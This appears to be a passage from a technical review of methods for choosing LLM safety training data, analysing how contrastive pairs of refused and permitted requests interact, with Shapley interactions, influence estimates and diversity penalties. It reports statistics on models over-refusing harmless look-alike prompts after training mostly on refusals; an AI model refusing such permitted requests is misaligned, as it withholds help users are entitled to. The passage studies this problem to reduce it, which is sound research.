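Some methods for choosing safety data don't account for over-refusal at all. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and trained a small classifier to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse. On harmful prompts, some models' predicted chance of refusal stays high throughout the reasoning, then drops in the last few tokens, and the models comply. The selection method, Cliff-as-a-Judge, scores each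 example by the size of this drop and keeps the examples with the highest scores.

A harmful prompt with a predicted refusal probability of 0.9 during the reasoning and 0.2 at the end would score 0.7. A harmless look-alike that the model wrongly refuses might have a probability of 0.9 at both points and so score zero, even though the model needs to learn from a good answer to it.

Training on 700 of about 40,000 examples cut the share of JailbreakBench attacks that succeeded from 32.0% to 5.0% for one model and from 31.2% to 3.0% for another. Training on all the examples cut it to 2.5% and 1.0%. Scores on two general reasoning benchmarks stayed within a point of the originals, but Yin and colleagues report no test on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A model trained on only 700 examples could still over-refuse, since three of Zbib and colleagues' models refused most harmless prompts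 after training on fewer than 350.

*DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) checks over-refusal only after selection. Its method chooses among preference pairs, which aren't contrastive pairs because both responses are to the same prompt. It takes the difference between the model's internal representations of the two responses and favours pairs whose difference is large and unlike the differences of pairs already chosen. But it squares the components of the difference, which discards their signs. A preference for refusing over answering can therefore look like a duplicate of the opposite preference, which would count against choosing both halves of a contrastive pair. The effect may be weaker in practice because real responses are unlikely to give exact opposites.

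The selection kept 30,000 of 259,000 preference pairs. After training on them, Llama 3.2 3B resisted 96.6% of attacks on average, compared with 74.6% before training and 97.7% with all the data. It refused 15.7% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 12.8% before training and 16.3% with all the data. Gemma 3 1B refused 22.3% of them after training on the selected pairs, compared with 21.8% before training and 25.0% with all the data. Over-refusal also rose only slightly with all the data, so the small increases after selection may be due more to the datasets than to the selection score.

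Zhang and colleagues also ran SDPO, the filter for difficult examples from *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, on Llama 3.1 8B. No attacks succeeded against the SDPO model on any of three benchmarks, while 0.2%, 3.5% and 0.0% succeeded against the DOG-DPO model. SDPO would rank first on a test with only harmful prompts, but its model refused 39% of WildJailbreak's benign prompts.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, reserve half of their 2,400 examples for over-refusal. They use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that people can often interpret, to look for features that are active more often in safety data than in ordinary instructions. They then repeatedly pick the prompt that covers the most new safety features per word. This score measures only feature coverage, while the quota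 brings in the over-refusal examples. Those examples start from prompts that tend to cause over-refusal, which language models rewrite until a safety classifier flags them but a stronger model still judges them harmless. The other half of the dataset pairs harmful prompts with safe responses.

They also trained on 2,400 examples of each kind alone, starting from the same Llama 3.1 model. The percentages are averages over several benchmarks.

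| Training data | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each | 95.6% | 72.3% |
| Harmful prompts only | 97.9% | 43.5% |
| Over-refusal prompts only | 72.6% | 81.9% |

Under the weighted utility, the mixture is the best of these three for any $w$ between 0.29 and 0.93. Above that range, a developer would do better to replace the over-refusal half with additional harmful prompts, and below it to do the reverse.

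Testing on only harmful prompts would also have hidden a large difference between two ways of choosing the features. When a language model labelled the safety features instead, the rate of safe responses to harmful prompts stayed at 95.6%, but the share of harmless prompts answered fell from 72.3% to 60.9%.

Even two tests of over-refusal can rank training sets differently. After training on all 262,000 WildJailbreak examples, the Llama model refused 6.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts but 48.7% of those in another benchmark, FalseReject. After training on Li and colleagues' 2,400 examples, it refused 34.8% and 10.5%. Li and colleagues based their rewriting process partly on FalseReject's, which may explain the low refusal rate on that benchmark. A developer who measured over-refusal with XSTest would choose WildJailbreak unless $w$ was above 0.82, while one who used FalseReject would choose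 the smaller dataset at every $w$.

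## How can the interaction between two examples be measured?

Once a developer has chosen a test, the most direct way to measure how two examples interact is to train the model four times: with neither example, with the refused member only, with the permitted member only, and with both. The rest of the training data stays the same. The interaction is

$$U(\text{both}) - U(\text{refused only}) - U(\text{permitted only}) + U(\text{neither})$$

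The examples are complementary if the result is positive and redundant if it is negative. When there is no other training data, the interaction is the pair's Harsanyi dividend, which was 50 for the idealised Python pair.

### Four training runs

The permitted-only run is easy to leave out because nobody would release a model trained that way, but without it we can't tell whether the permitted examples need the refusals to help. Harmless data might make a model answer more look-alikes whatever else is in the data, in which case the permitted examples would have produced the improvement on their own.

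The test also has to include both harmful and harmless prompts. With the invented numbers used for the weighted utility, the interaction is $80 - 30 - 100 + 100 = 50$ points on harmless look-alikes but $85 - 95 - 10 + 10 = -10$ on harmful prompts. A developer who tested only harmful prompts would conclude that the two examples are redundant.

Noise is a bigger problem for interactions than for single runs because the calculation combines four noisy results. If each result varies across random seeds with a standard deviation of about 3 points, the interaction has a standard deviation of 6 points with one seed per run and 2.7 points with five, which is accurate enough for a large group of pairs. But splitting the improvement in López-Ávila and colleagues' experiment among its counterparts gives each about 0.006 points. Measuring an interaction of that size to within half its value would take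 about 4 million seeds for each of the four runs.

Developers therefore have to measure groups of pairs. The interaction between a group of refusals and a group of permitted requests includes every combination of a refusal and a permitted request, not only the matched pairs, so a positive result doesn't show that matching matters. Swapping partners, as suggested earlier for Xue and colleagues' rewrites, would test whether it does.

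The safety studies closest to this design each lack at least one of the four runs. *WildTeaming at Scale* has three. Its baseline is Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on about 300,000 general examples without refusals. The second run adds harmful prompts with refusals, and the third adds both those and harmless prompts with answers. The table shows results on new jailbreaks and on harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks.

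| Safety data added | Jailbreaks resisted | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 99.2% |
| Harmful prompts only | 99.8% | 45.6% |
| Harmless prompts only | not reported | not reported |
| Both | 98.3% | 98.4% |

Even without the missing run, we can put a lower limit on the interaction for look-alikes. A model trained on the harmless prompts alone can't answer more than 100% of them, so the interaction is at least $98.4 - 45.6 - 100 + 99.2 = 52$ points. The two groups are strongly complementary here, mainly because the model answered nearly all the look-alikes to begin with, so the harmless data had little to fix until the refusals were added. On jailbreaks, the interaction would be about $-1.5$ points if the harmless prompts alone left resistance at 29%.

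The same models show almost no interaction on XSTest. They refused 8.4% of its harmless prompts when trained without safety data, 10.0% when trained with only harmful prompts, and 8.8% when trained with both harmful and harmless prompts, so there was very little over-refusal for the harmless data to reduce.

Gupta and colleagues trained their harmless-only control on ordinary prompts, not look-alikes, so their results also give only a lower limit on the interaction. For the 8B model, that limit is 26 points with the random half of the jailbreaks and 12 with the hardest half, both from a single seed. López-Ávila and colleagues and Xue and colleagues also omitted the permitted-only run from their main experiments. Li and colleagues trained on each kind of data separately, but they kept the mixture at 2,400 examples in total, so it had only half as many of each kind as the separate runs.

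### Averaging over the rest of the data

Four runs measure the interaction against only one background. In Example B, each half of a 10-point pair has a copy. The interaction between $a_1$ and $b_1$ is 10 if both copies are absent from the background and 0 if both are present.

The Shapley interaction index averages over backgrounds. Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced it in 1999. Write $\Delta_{ab}(S)$ for the four-run calculation with $S$ as the background:

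$$\Delta_{ab}(S) = U(S \cup \{a,b\}) - U(S \cup \{a\}) - U(S \cup \{b\}) + U(S)$$

The index averages this over all backgrounds of each size, then over the sizes:

$$I(a,b) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k=0}^{n-2}\binom{n-2}{k}^{-1}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{a,b\},\ |S|=k}\Delta_{ab}(S)$$

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, treat this measure as one of a family of indices that differ only in how they weight subset sizes, as semivalues do.

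In Example B, we can ignore $c$ and $d$ because they add the same amount everywhere. That leaves two other examples as possible background.

| Other halves in the background | $a_1$ with $b_1$ | $a_1$ with its copy $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| One | 0 | −10 |
| Two | 0 | −10 |
| Index (the average) | 3.33 | −6.67 |

An $a$ and a $b$ complete a pair only if the background contains no copy of either. Two copies of $a$ are redundant if the background contains a $b$, because either copy can pair with it.

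Individual scores rank all four halves equally, but the interactions show that a $b$ should follow $a_1$. They would also solve Fried's case, in which every semivalue gives four examples a score of zero, because the interaction is $+10$ between $p$ and $q$ and $-10$ between $p$ and $r$.

These numbers aren't shares of credit, because they don't have to add up to the total. *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains that Grabisch and Roubens extended the Shapley value to groups mainly by dropping that condition. In Example B, the six interactions among the halves add up to zero. A later variant, the Shapley–Taylor index, restores the condition by giving $+5$ to each pairing of an $a$ with a $b$ and $-5$ to each pairing of a half with its copy, which add up to 10.

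Computing either index exactly requires the utility of every subset, so it is practical only for a few groups of data. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) did this for eight groups by retraining a simple classifier on all 256 subsets. They used the exact interactions to check estimates based on 64 or fewer of those subsets.

With more data, researchers usually train on a sample of subsets, fit a faster model that predicts utility from which examples are present, and calculate interactions from that model. Correcting the faster model's errors is harder for pairs than for single examples. Thies and colleagues prove that, for one common correction, the upper bound on the variance grows with $\log n$ for individual Shapley values but with $n$ for pairs. They recommend this correction mainly when there are fewer than 30 items.

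Heidari and colleagues also tested how much ignoring interactions worsens predictions of training results. They trained small transformers to chain three arithmetic steps, using 24 groups of data that each taught one kind of step. Groups that taught the same step were redundant and groups that taught different steps were complementary, much as in Example B. The table shows the error of three kinds of model in predicting the results of new training runs.

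| Prediction model | Error after 512 runs | Error after 1,024 runs |
|---|---|---|
| One number per group | 0.687 | 0.669 |
| Plus a number for each pair | 0.467 | 0.348 |
| Tensor network (interactions of any size) | 0.188 | 0.071 |

Doubling the number of runs barely improved the model that used one number per group, so its form was the problem rather than a lack of data. Adding pairwise terms helped a lot but did not capture the larger interactions.

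Heidari and colleagues designed that task to have strong interactions. But when they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on facts about sports and music, the additive model explained 58% of the variation between runs, the pairwise model 57%, and a tensor network 67%. So pairwise terms don't always improve predictions, even when interactions among more than two examples seem to matter.

### Exact interactions for nearest neighbours

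For a nearest-neighbour classifier, we can compute every pairwise interaction exactly without retraining. Take one test input and a classifier that uses only the closest training example. Let $i$ be closer to the test input than $j$. If the background contains anything closer than $j$, the interaction is zero. Otherwise, adding $j$ alone replaces the answer of the closest background example, $m$, while adding $j$ after $i$ changes nothing. Counting a correct label as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the interaction is

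$$\text{correct}(m) - \text{correct}(j)$$

The closer example, $i$, stops $j$ from determining the answer, which is useful if $j$ is wrong for this input and wasteful if $j$ is right. The label of $i$ doesn't affect the interaction.

A contrastive pair is complementary because one member can prevent an error that the other would cause alone. Suppose the background consists of refusals. On a harmful test prompt, the permitted member alone would lead to the wrong answer, and adding the refused member prevents that. The interaction is 1 on the harmful prompt and 0 on its harmless counterpart, so it averages 0.5.

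With no other data, the result depends on how we score an empty training set. KNN-Shapley scores it as a failure, which gives the pair an interaction of $1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0 = 0$. Scoring it as a random guess, as Wang and Jia suggested, gives 0.5. In a large dataset, this choice has little effect on the index because the empty set accounts for only one of the $n-1$ background sizes.

Belaid, ElMekki and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Data Shapley Interaction Calculation from O(2n) to O(tn2) for KNN models*, compute the Shapley–Taylor version for any number of neighbours $K$. For one test input, they sort the $n$ training examples from nearest to farthest. Let $c_j$ be $1/K$ if example $j$ has the correct label and 0 otherwise. They start with the two farthest examples,

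$$\phi_{n-1,n} = -\frac{2(n-K)}{n(n-1)}\,c_n$$

and work inwards:

$$\phi_{j-2,j-1} = \phi_{j-1,j} + \frac{2(j-K-1)}{(j-2)(j-1)}\,(c_j - c_{j-1}) \quad \text{for } j > K+1$$

For a given test input, each example $j$ has the same interaction with every example closer to that input than $j$ is, so the algorithm copies the value instead of recalculating it. It then averages over the test inputs, after which the interaction depends on both examples. Belaid and colleagues note that switching to the Grabisch–Roubens index only requires changing the coefficients.

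Computing time grows as $tn^2$ for $n$ training examples and $t$ test inputs. With 10,000 training examples and 1,000 test inputs, that is about $10^{11}$ simple steps, which a modern computer can manage. Memory is the tighter limit. In the shapiq Python library's tutorial *Data Valuation with Nearest Neighbor Explainers*, scoring 100,000 examples individually takes about 0.18 seconds per test input. A full table of their pairwise interactions would have $10^{10}$ entries and take up about 80 gigabytes.

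Belaid and colleagues tried the method on artificial data with two classes arranged in concentric circles. Examples of the same class had strongly negative interactions, and examples of different classes had almost none. This result is probably not very informative about contrastive pairs, because the circles are well separated and an example from the other class would rarely be close enough to determine an answer.

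### Estimating interactions from gradients

Interactions computed with a nearest-neighbour classifier describe a language model only as well as the classifier approximates it. Heo and colleagues instead estimate interactions from the model's own gradients. An ordinary influence function adds up the effects of single examples, which leaves out interactions. Similarly, according to *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026), additive models fitted to training runs on different tasks match influence functions when the interactions between tasks are close to zero.

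Heo and colleagues take $f$ to be a loss on the target set, so lower is better. Let $u_i = H^{-1}g_i$, with the gradient $g_i$ and the training curvature $H$ as before. Removing a group $S$ moves the model's parameters by about $u_S/n$, where $u_S$ is the sum of the members' $u_i$, and adding $S$ moves them by about $-u_S/n$. An influence function assumes that $f$ changes in a straight line as the parameters move. Heo and colleagues add the next term, which uses the curvature of the target loss, $H_f$. When $S$ is added, the loss changes by approximately

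$$-\frac{1}{n}\nabla f^\top u_S + \frac{1}{2n^2}\,u_S^\top H_f\, u_S$$

When $S$ is removed, it changes by approximately

$$+\frac{1}{n}\nabla f^\top u_S + \frac{1}{2n^2}\,u_S^\top H_f\, u_S$$

For a pair, the last term contains one part for each example alone and a joint part, $\kappa(a,b)/n^2$, where

$$\kappa(a,b) = u_a^\top H_f\, u_b$$

Because $f$ is a loss, a negative $\kappa$ means the examples are complementary. Adding both lowers the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. $\kappa$ has the same sign for removal, so removing both raises the loss by less than the sum of the increases from removing each alone. Example A shows the same pattern, since removing either half loses 10 points and removing both also loses only 10.

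For logistic regression, Heo and colleagues derive an exact formula for $\kappa$:

$$\kappa(a,b) = (p_a - y_a)(p_b - y_b)\; x_a^\top M\, x_b, \qquad M = H^{-1}H_f H^{-1}$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of label 1 and $y$ is the actual label, so the error $p - y$ is negative for examples with label 1 and positive for examples with label 0. Two examples with similar inputs, meaning that $x_a^\top M x_b$ is positive, are therefore complementary ($\kappa < 0$) if their labels differ and redundant ($\kappa > 0$) if their labels match.

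However, two inputs with nearly identical wording aren't always similar in this sense. In the two-feature example, the refused member is $(1, 0.1)$ and the permitted member is $(1, -0.1)$. With the pair's own curvature and a matching target set, the shared wording contributes 4 to $x_a^\top M x_b$ and the distinguishing detail contributes $-4$, so $\kappa$ is zero. The two members are complementary on the wording, because they push its weight in opposite directions, but redundant on the detail, because they push its weight in the same direction. Damping of 0.01 shrinks the detail's contribution, and with both weights at zero, $\kappa$ becomes $-0.88$. The same damping made the permitted member's individual score negative, so a pair's value can be missing from the individual scores but appear in the interaction under the same setting.

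Heo and colleagues extend the formula to neural networks by replacing each input with the gradients of the model's outputs. With three or more classes, the rule about labels does not always hold. If the model wrongly assigns both examples to a third class, training on either one pushes it away from that class, so the examples can be redundant even though their labels differ. A language model chooses among many thousands of next tokens, so the formula doesn't guarantee that a refusal and a helpful answer are complementary.

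### Choosing data with the interaction term

Heo and colleagues turn the estimate into a selection method that adds one example at a time. With $S$ as the examples selected so far, it adds the candidate with the lowest value of

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\Big(\sum_{j \in S}\kappa(i,j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa(i,i)\Big) - \frac{1}{n}\nabla f^\top u_i$$

The sum over $S$ is the candidate's total interaction with the examples selected so far. The method keeps a running total of $H_f u_S$, so it doesn't need to compute a table of all pairs.

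In the two-feature example, this method can eventually select permitted members. For the model that leans towards answering, with damping of 0.01, it starts by adding refused members, as top-k selection would. Each one makes further refused members less useful to add and permitted members more useful. Permitted members become the better choice once the number of selected refused members reaches about 24% of the size of the original training set. A much smaller selection would still contain only refused members.

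Their experiments first tested how well the estimates predict the effects of retraining. They used six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression on handwritten digits to a small image network on CIFAR-10, including two regression tasks. For each combination, they retrained without each of 50 groups, usually of 400 examples, and compared the rankings of the estimated and actual effects. The interaction term improved the rank correlation in every case, by up to 0.67. Groups were the same size within each combination, so differences in group size can't explain the result, though they may partly explain Koh and colleagues' high correlations. Basu and colleagues' correction was unstable by comparison.

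These groups mostly tested redundancy, though. Each consisted of one example and the examples for which the model made the most similar predictions, so most members probably had the same label. The evidence for complementary examples is a comparison of average $\kappa$ between classes. The lowest values were for similar-looking images from different classes, as expected from the formula, but Heo and colleagues didn't retrain on such pairs to check that they were complementary.

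They then used the method to choose 13,534 of about 270,000 instruction-tuning examples for Llama 3.1 8B, separately for each of seven tasks. The gradients came from a model trained on 13,534 randomly chosen examples, so the selection was large enough for interactions to matter. The table gives the average score over the seven tasks and the scores on the two tasks where the method didn't come first.

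| Selection method | Average of seven tasks | GSM8K (maths) | ECQA (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.00 | 46.75 | 69.85 |
| Additive influence | 57.31 | 19.35 | 69.52 |
| LESS | 61.17 | 41.83 | 71.19 |
| RDS+ (text similarity) | 61.09 | 58.44 | 70.88 |
| NV-Embed (text similarity) | 61.82 | 57.97 | 71.75 |
| With the interaction term | 66.85 | 52.69 | 71.17 |

Additive influence is the full method without the interaction term, so the 9.5-point gap between them is good evidence that interactions matter for selection. Half of that gap comes from GSM8K, where additive selection did exceptionally badly. Heo and colleagues suggest that the text-similarity methods led on GSM8K because its problems are so alike that finding near-matches works well. The interaction term also required little compute. Both influence methods took about 31 GPU-hours in total, compared with 315 for LESS,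 and the step-by-step selection added less than a minute per task.

All seven tasks test maths, common sense, science or reading comprehension, and none involves refusals. The gains could come entirely from avoiding near-duplicates. In the small image experiments, additive selection chose mostly from a few classes when selecting few examples, while adding the interaction term kept the classes about as varied as in random selection. A safety version would need to include both harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes in the target set, and count how many refusals were selected together with their permitted counterparts.

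The approximations that make the method feasible may also affect contrastive pairs more than duplicates. Heo and colleagues replace the exact curvature of the training loss with a simpler matrix, add damping, and ignore curvature between layers. For Llama, they also compress each gradient into a much smaller space. Two duplicates have nearly the same gradient before and after compression, so the method should still detect their redundancy. The detail that separates a refused request from its permitted counterpart may account for only a small part of either gradient, so compression could lose it.

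## Do methods that choose whole sets keep contrastive pairs?

Heo and colleagues' interaction term can raise the score of a permitted request once the selection holds enough refusals. Many other methods also compare each candidate with the examples already selected, but most do so to avoid picking similar ones. This works well for paraphrases, but the halves of a contrastive pair are also similar, so we need to know whether a method can reward examples that are worth more together or only penalise similarity.

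### Adding one example at a time

Greedy selection starts with nothing and repeatedly adds the example that raises utility most. If adding an example never lowers utility and returns always diminish, a 1978 result guarantees that greedy selection reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible utility. The guarantee doesn't cover complementary examples. In Example B, with room for three, greedy selection takes $c$ for 6 points and $d$ for 3, because neither half of a pair adds anything alone. The third example then adds nothing, so the total is 9, whereas $c$ with one $a$ and one $b$ would give 16.

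Real pairs may be easier for greedy selection to find, because one half often has an effect on its own. In the invented numbers from the weighted utility, where $w$ is the weight on harmful prompts, the refused member alone raises refusals of harmful prompts by 85 points and lowers answers to harmless ones by 70, so it improves utility if $w$ is above 0.45. Greedy selection would then add it, and adding the permitted member would usually improve utility further. But the whole pair improves utility whenever $w$ is above 0.21. Between those two values, greedy selection adds neither half as long as any other example improves utility. A test with XSTest's mix of prompts, where $w$ is 0.44, falls just inside that range.

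True greedy selection also requires a training run for every candidate at every step. Choosing 100 examples from 1,000 takes 95,050 runs, so practical methods predict what a candidate would add.

### Learning how two texts interact

Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, learn to make that prediction from pairs. Their method, Group-MATES, chooses web text for pretraining a language model. They take a partly trained model, train it on two texts in turn, and measure how much its loss falls on 128 reference examples. They repeat this for about 80,000 pairs and train a small text encoder to predict the results with the formula

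$$\text{joint effect} = I_1 + \alpha\left(1 - \frac{s}{\beta}\right) I_2$$

$I_1$ and $I_2$ are the predicted effects of the two texts individually, and $s$ is the similarity of their embeddings (the encoder's numerical representations), from $-1$ to 1. The encoder learns $\alpha$ and $\beta$ during training, and both start at 1. At those starting values, a second text with a similarity of 0.9 to the first counts for a tenth of its individual effect. An unrelated text counts in full, and one with a similarity of $-1$ counts double. To build a large set, the method adds one text at a time. It pairs each candidate with every text selected so far, adds up the predictions for those pairs, and chooses the candidate with the best total.

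The table gives the average score on 22 tasks. MATES is an earlier method that scores texts individually.

| Selection | 412M-parameter model | 1.4B-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.21356 | 0.29456 |
| MATES | 0.22260 | 0.30288 |
| Group-MATES without the similarity term | 0.22737 | not reported |
| Group-MATES | 0.23514 | 0.30685 |

The advantage over individual scoring is about a third as large for the bigger model as for the smaller one. For the smaller model, removing the similarity term, which models interactions between examples, reduces the gain over random selection by about a third. Nearly nine tenths of that reduction comes from the five symbolic problem-solving tasks.

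The formula can represent complementary texts only through low or negative similarity. This works for one of Yu and colleagues' examples, in which one text solves a problem using greatest common divisors and the other defines them. But Yu and colleagues found that the encoder was good at detecting texts that partly cancel each other and poor at detecting texts that amplify each other, especially in the most extreme cases.

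A contrastive pair would probably score badly under this formula. If the encoder gives its halves a similarity of 0.9, the second half loses most of its value, whatever its response is. The formula also multiplies by $I_2$, so if both halves have an individual effect of zero, as in Example A, it predicts zero for the pair at any similarity. These are inferences from the formula, since the experiments used web text, not paired requests. Training could move the two halves' embeddings apart, because the encoder learns from measured effects. One published example isn't encouraging, though. It pairs a text on how parents should pass on their values with one on the changing role of teachers. Yu and colleagues describe the two perspectives on education as misaligned, and both the measurement and the encoder classed the texts as cancelling.

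### Deduplication and diversity penalties

Semantic deduplication applies a stricter version of the same penalty. SemDeDup, as *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes it, embeds each example and groups the embeddings into clusters. Within each cluster, it treats examples whose similarity is above a threshold as duplicates, however useful they might be together.

*DecomposeRL* (2026) uses a rule of this kind on claims that a model learns to verify. It keeps the first claim and removes later ones whose similarity to it is 0.70 or more. The description of the rule doesn't mention labels, so the rule may remove one of two claims that differ only in "rose" and "fell", even when one is true and the other false. The result also depends on the order of the data. If a developer applied the rule to the prompts in a safety dataset that listed all its refusals first, it would keep the refused prompt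 in every close pair and remove the permitted one. The remaining data would be much like the refusal-only sets that caused severe over-refusal. Embedding the prompt and response together would make this less likely, because a refusal and a helpful answer are very different texts.

There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. *Fine-T2I* (2026), which describes a dataset of prompts for image generators, warns that deduplication by word overlap can remove prompts that share a template but differ in meaning. It uses embeddings with a threshold of 0.8 instead. That should help when the embeddings capture the difference in meaning, but they may not when only one word differs.

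A rule that uses labels can do the opposite. *SEA-Guard* (2026) prunes safety data by measuring how strongly each word is associated with the labels "safe" and "unsafe", then removing examples whose label is easy to predict from single words. If "kill" appears only in unsafe prompts, it predicts the label well, and the rule tends to remove prompts that contain it. If "kill" appears equally often in safe and unsafe prompts and the two labels are equally common, its association with both is zero. The words shared by a contrastive pair appear equally often under both labels, so the rule should tend to keep the pair. It could still remove pairs that all depend on the same distinguishing word, such as "person".

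Diversity penalties discourage similar examples rather than deleting them, but they usually ignore labels too. A determinantal point process, for example, weights each set by the determinant of its similarity matrix. For two examples with similarity $s$, that is $1 - s^2$, so a pair with a similarity of 0.9 has a weight of 0.19, compared with 1 for two unrelated examples. Facility location scores a set by adding up the similarity of each example in the pool to its closest selected example. Once one half of a close pair is selected, the other half adds little to the score because it is already well represented.

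Zhang, Wang and Li (2026), in *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples*, tested facility location and the determinantal method on a pool of 50,000 instruction examples in eight areas, including maths, code and dialogue. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,000 selected examples and scored each selection by how much the model's loss on held-out data fell, so higher is better. Random selection scored 0.549, facility location 0.554 and the determinantal method 0.581. Their own method, Mixture-then-Select, scored 0.694. It first predicts how many examples to take from each area, then takes the highest-scoring examples in that area. The first step can take into account how areas complement each other. Zhang and colleagues found that complementary areas were common in this pool, while examples within an area tended to be redundant.

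Much of that gain doesn't require estimating interactions. With the same compute-intensive individual scores, a single ranking of the whole pool reached 0.603, and taking equal numbers of examples from each area reached 0.666. The predicted mixture added only 0.028. With LESS scores, which take less compute, Mixture-then-Select reached 0.591, barely above the determinantal method.

For safety data, a developer could treat refused and permitted requests as two areas, and the first step would then choose how much of each to include. But the second step still ranks examples individually, so it could easily take only the refused member of some pairs and only the permitted member of others.

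### One Shapley score for each test case

The method that Tian and colleagues propose, NASH, keeps more information about what each example does. It calculates a separate Shapley value $\phi_i(v)$ for each training example $i$ and each validation example $v$, based on whether the model gets $v$ right. This takes hardly any more computing than ordinary Data Shapley, which averages the same results over all the validation examples. NASH then looks for the set $M$ that maximises

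$$\sum_v -\exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{i \in M} \phi_i(v)\Big)$$

The inner sum is the set's total score for one validation example. The outer function flattens as that total rises, so increasing a low total adds more to the objective than the same increase for a validation example that the selected data already cover well. The constant $\lambda$ controls how quickly the function flattens. If NASH only added up the totals, it would select the same examples as an ordinary Shapley ranking.

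The idealised Python pair shows what the separate scores reveal. With one harmful and one harmless validation prompt, they are:

| | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused member | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Permitted member | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The averages are identical, but the separate scores show that the refused member damages the harmless prompt and the permitted member repairs it. With $\lambda = 1$, adding the permitted member raises the objective by 0.39 if the set is empty and by 0.65 if it already contains the refused member. The gain is larger in the second case because the refused member has pushed the harmless prompt's total below zero, where the function is steep. NASH therefore favors selecting the two together.

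NASH's objective can't favor keeping both halves of every contrastive pair. Suppose the model gets a test prompt right only when both halves are in the data, and neither half does anything alone. Each half then has a score of 0.5 for that prompt. The first one selected raises the objective by 0.39 and the second by only 0.24, as if they were partly redundant. When no score is negative, the objective has diminishing returns, which give the greedy algorithm its 63% guarantee but rule out any reward for complementary examples. Safety pairs may more often be of a kind the objective can favor, since training on refusals alone clearly does damage that harmless examples can repair.

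Tian and colleagues' theory assumes that a training example never helps a given test case in one dataset and harms it in another, though it may have no effect in some. The idealised Python pair meets this condition because the refused member never helps the harmless prompt and the permitted member never harms it.

Boundary examples can break the condition when a model learns from the detail that separates them. For example, a linear model might have one weight for the shared wording and another for the detail, and refuse when the weighted sum is positive. The refused member has features $(1, 0.5)$ and the harmless test prompt has $(1, -0.5)$. Training chooses the smallest weights among those that best fit the labels, which are $+1$ for refuse and $-1$ for answer.

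- If the refused member is the only training example, the weights are 0.8 and 0.4. The harmless prompt scores 0.6, and the model wrongly refuses it. Without any training the model would have answered, so the refusal did harm.
- Now suppose the data already contain three requests with the shared wording and no distinguishing detail, $(1, 0)$, of which two are refused and one is answered. The weights are 1/3 and 0, so the model refuses the harmless prompt. Adding the refused member leaves the first weight at 1/3 but raises the second to 4/3. The harmless prompt now scores $-1/3$, and the model answers it correctly.

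So the same refusal harms the prompt in one dataset and helps it in another, because there the other examples already determine the weight on the shared wording. Averaging the refusal's effect over datasets would hide this difference.

Tian and colleagues found few violations in a logistic regression on Wind, a standard classification dataset. About 1 in 4,000 sampled contributions had the wrong sign for the median training example, and about 1 in 600 for the worst. These rates are less reassuring than they look, because adding one example usually leaves a given prediction unchanged, which can't count as a violation, and because Wind has no deliberately written contrastive pairs.

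NASH beat random selection and ordinary Data Shapley at every selection size in the main experiments, which used logistic regressions on three datasets, and BERT and Llama 2 7B fine-tuned to classify film reviews, paraphrases and logical entailment. It also did better when some training labels were wrong. Accuracy was measured on the same validation data used to compute the scores, so some of the improvement may be a closer fit to those examples. Even so, the consistency across models suggests that keeping the validation examples separate preserves useful information. For safety data, it would do so only if the validation set included harmless look-alikes.

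### Covering the data

Bai and Zhi argue that an example's value should be a function of what has already been selected, not a fixed number. For linear models they measure this value by how much of the data's variation the example newly covers:

$$g_i(S) = u^\top \Sigma\, u$$

Here $u$ is the part of the example's features that the selected examples don't span, scaled to length 1. The matrix $\Sigma$ is the average outer product of the data's feature vectors, which measures how much the data vary in each direction. If the example adds no new direction, its value is zero.

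This account handles copies well, but it treats contrastive pairs much like copies. In the earlier two-feature example, the refused member was $(1, 0.1)$ and the permitted member was $(1, -0.1)$. If $\Sigma$ is computed from the pair itself, the permitted member has a value of 0.99 when selected first and 0.02 when selected after the refused member. The calculation doesn't use the permitted member's response. Coverage can stand in for accuracy here only because Bai and Zhi assume that examples in a group the model represents alike all have the same correct label. A close contrastive pair breaks that assumption if both members fall in the same group.

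Coverage methods can fail on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the type of bird usually goes with the background. The image model grouped the photographs mainly by background. With 20 images selected, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background was 21–23% for the coverage methods, 36% for random selection, and 67% for a selection balanced across the four true combinations. A text embedding that captures wording better than harm might cause a similar failure in safety data.

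Dividing the data by label before measuring coverage looks more promising. Bai and Zhi selected 100 images from CIFAR-100 using only its 20 broad labels, then tested a classifier on the 100 finer classes.

| Selection | Accuracy on the finer classes |
|---|---|
| Most typical images within each broad label | 24.0% |
| Random images within each broad label | 26.6% |
| Coverage, ignoring labels | 39.2% |
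| Coverage within each broad label | 41.9% |
| Balanced using the finer labels | 47.4% |

If a developer measured coverage separately for refusals and answers, selecting one half of a contrastive pair would never make the other look redundant, because each would be compared only with examples that have the same type of response. Deduplicating the two groups separately could still remove repeated refusals without treating a permitted request as a copy of a refused one. Neither change guarantees that the selected refusals and answers would come from the same pairs.

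Coverage methods also need protection from bad data. When Bai and Zhi corrupted 30% of the CIFAR-100 pool with unusual features and random labels, 97% of the examples selected by facility location were corrupted, and accuracy fell to 1.1%. Restricting the pool to its more typical half before selection raised accuracy to 38.7%, compared with 15.6% for random selection. A typicality filter might also remove unusual but correct boundary examples, so a developer would need to exempt recorded pairs or check them separately.

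### Scoring the pair as a unit

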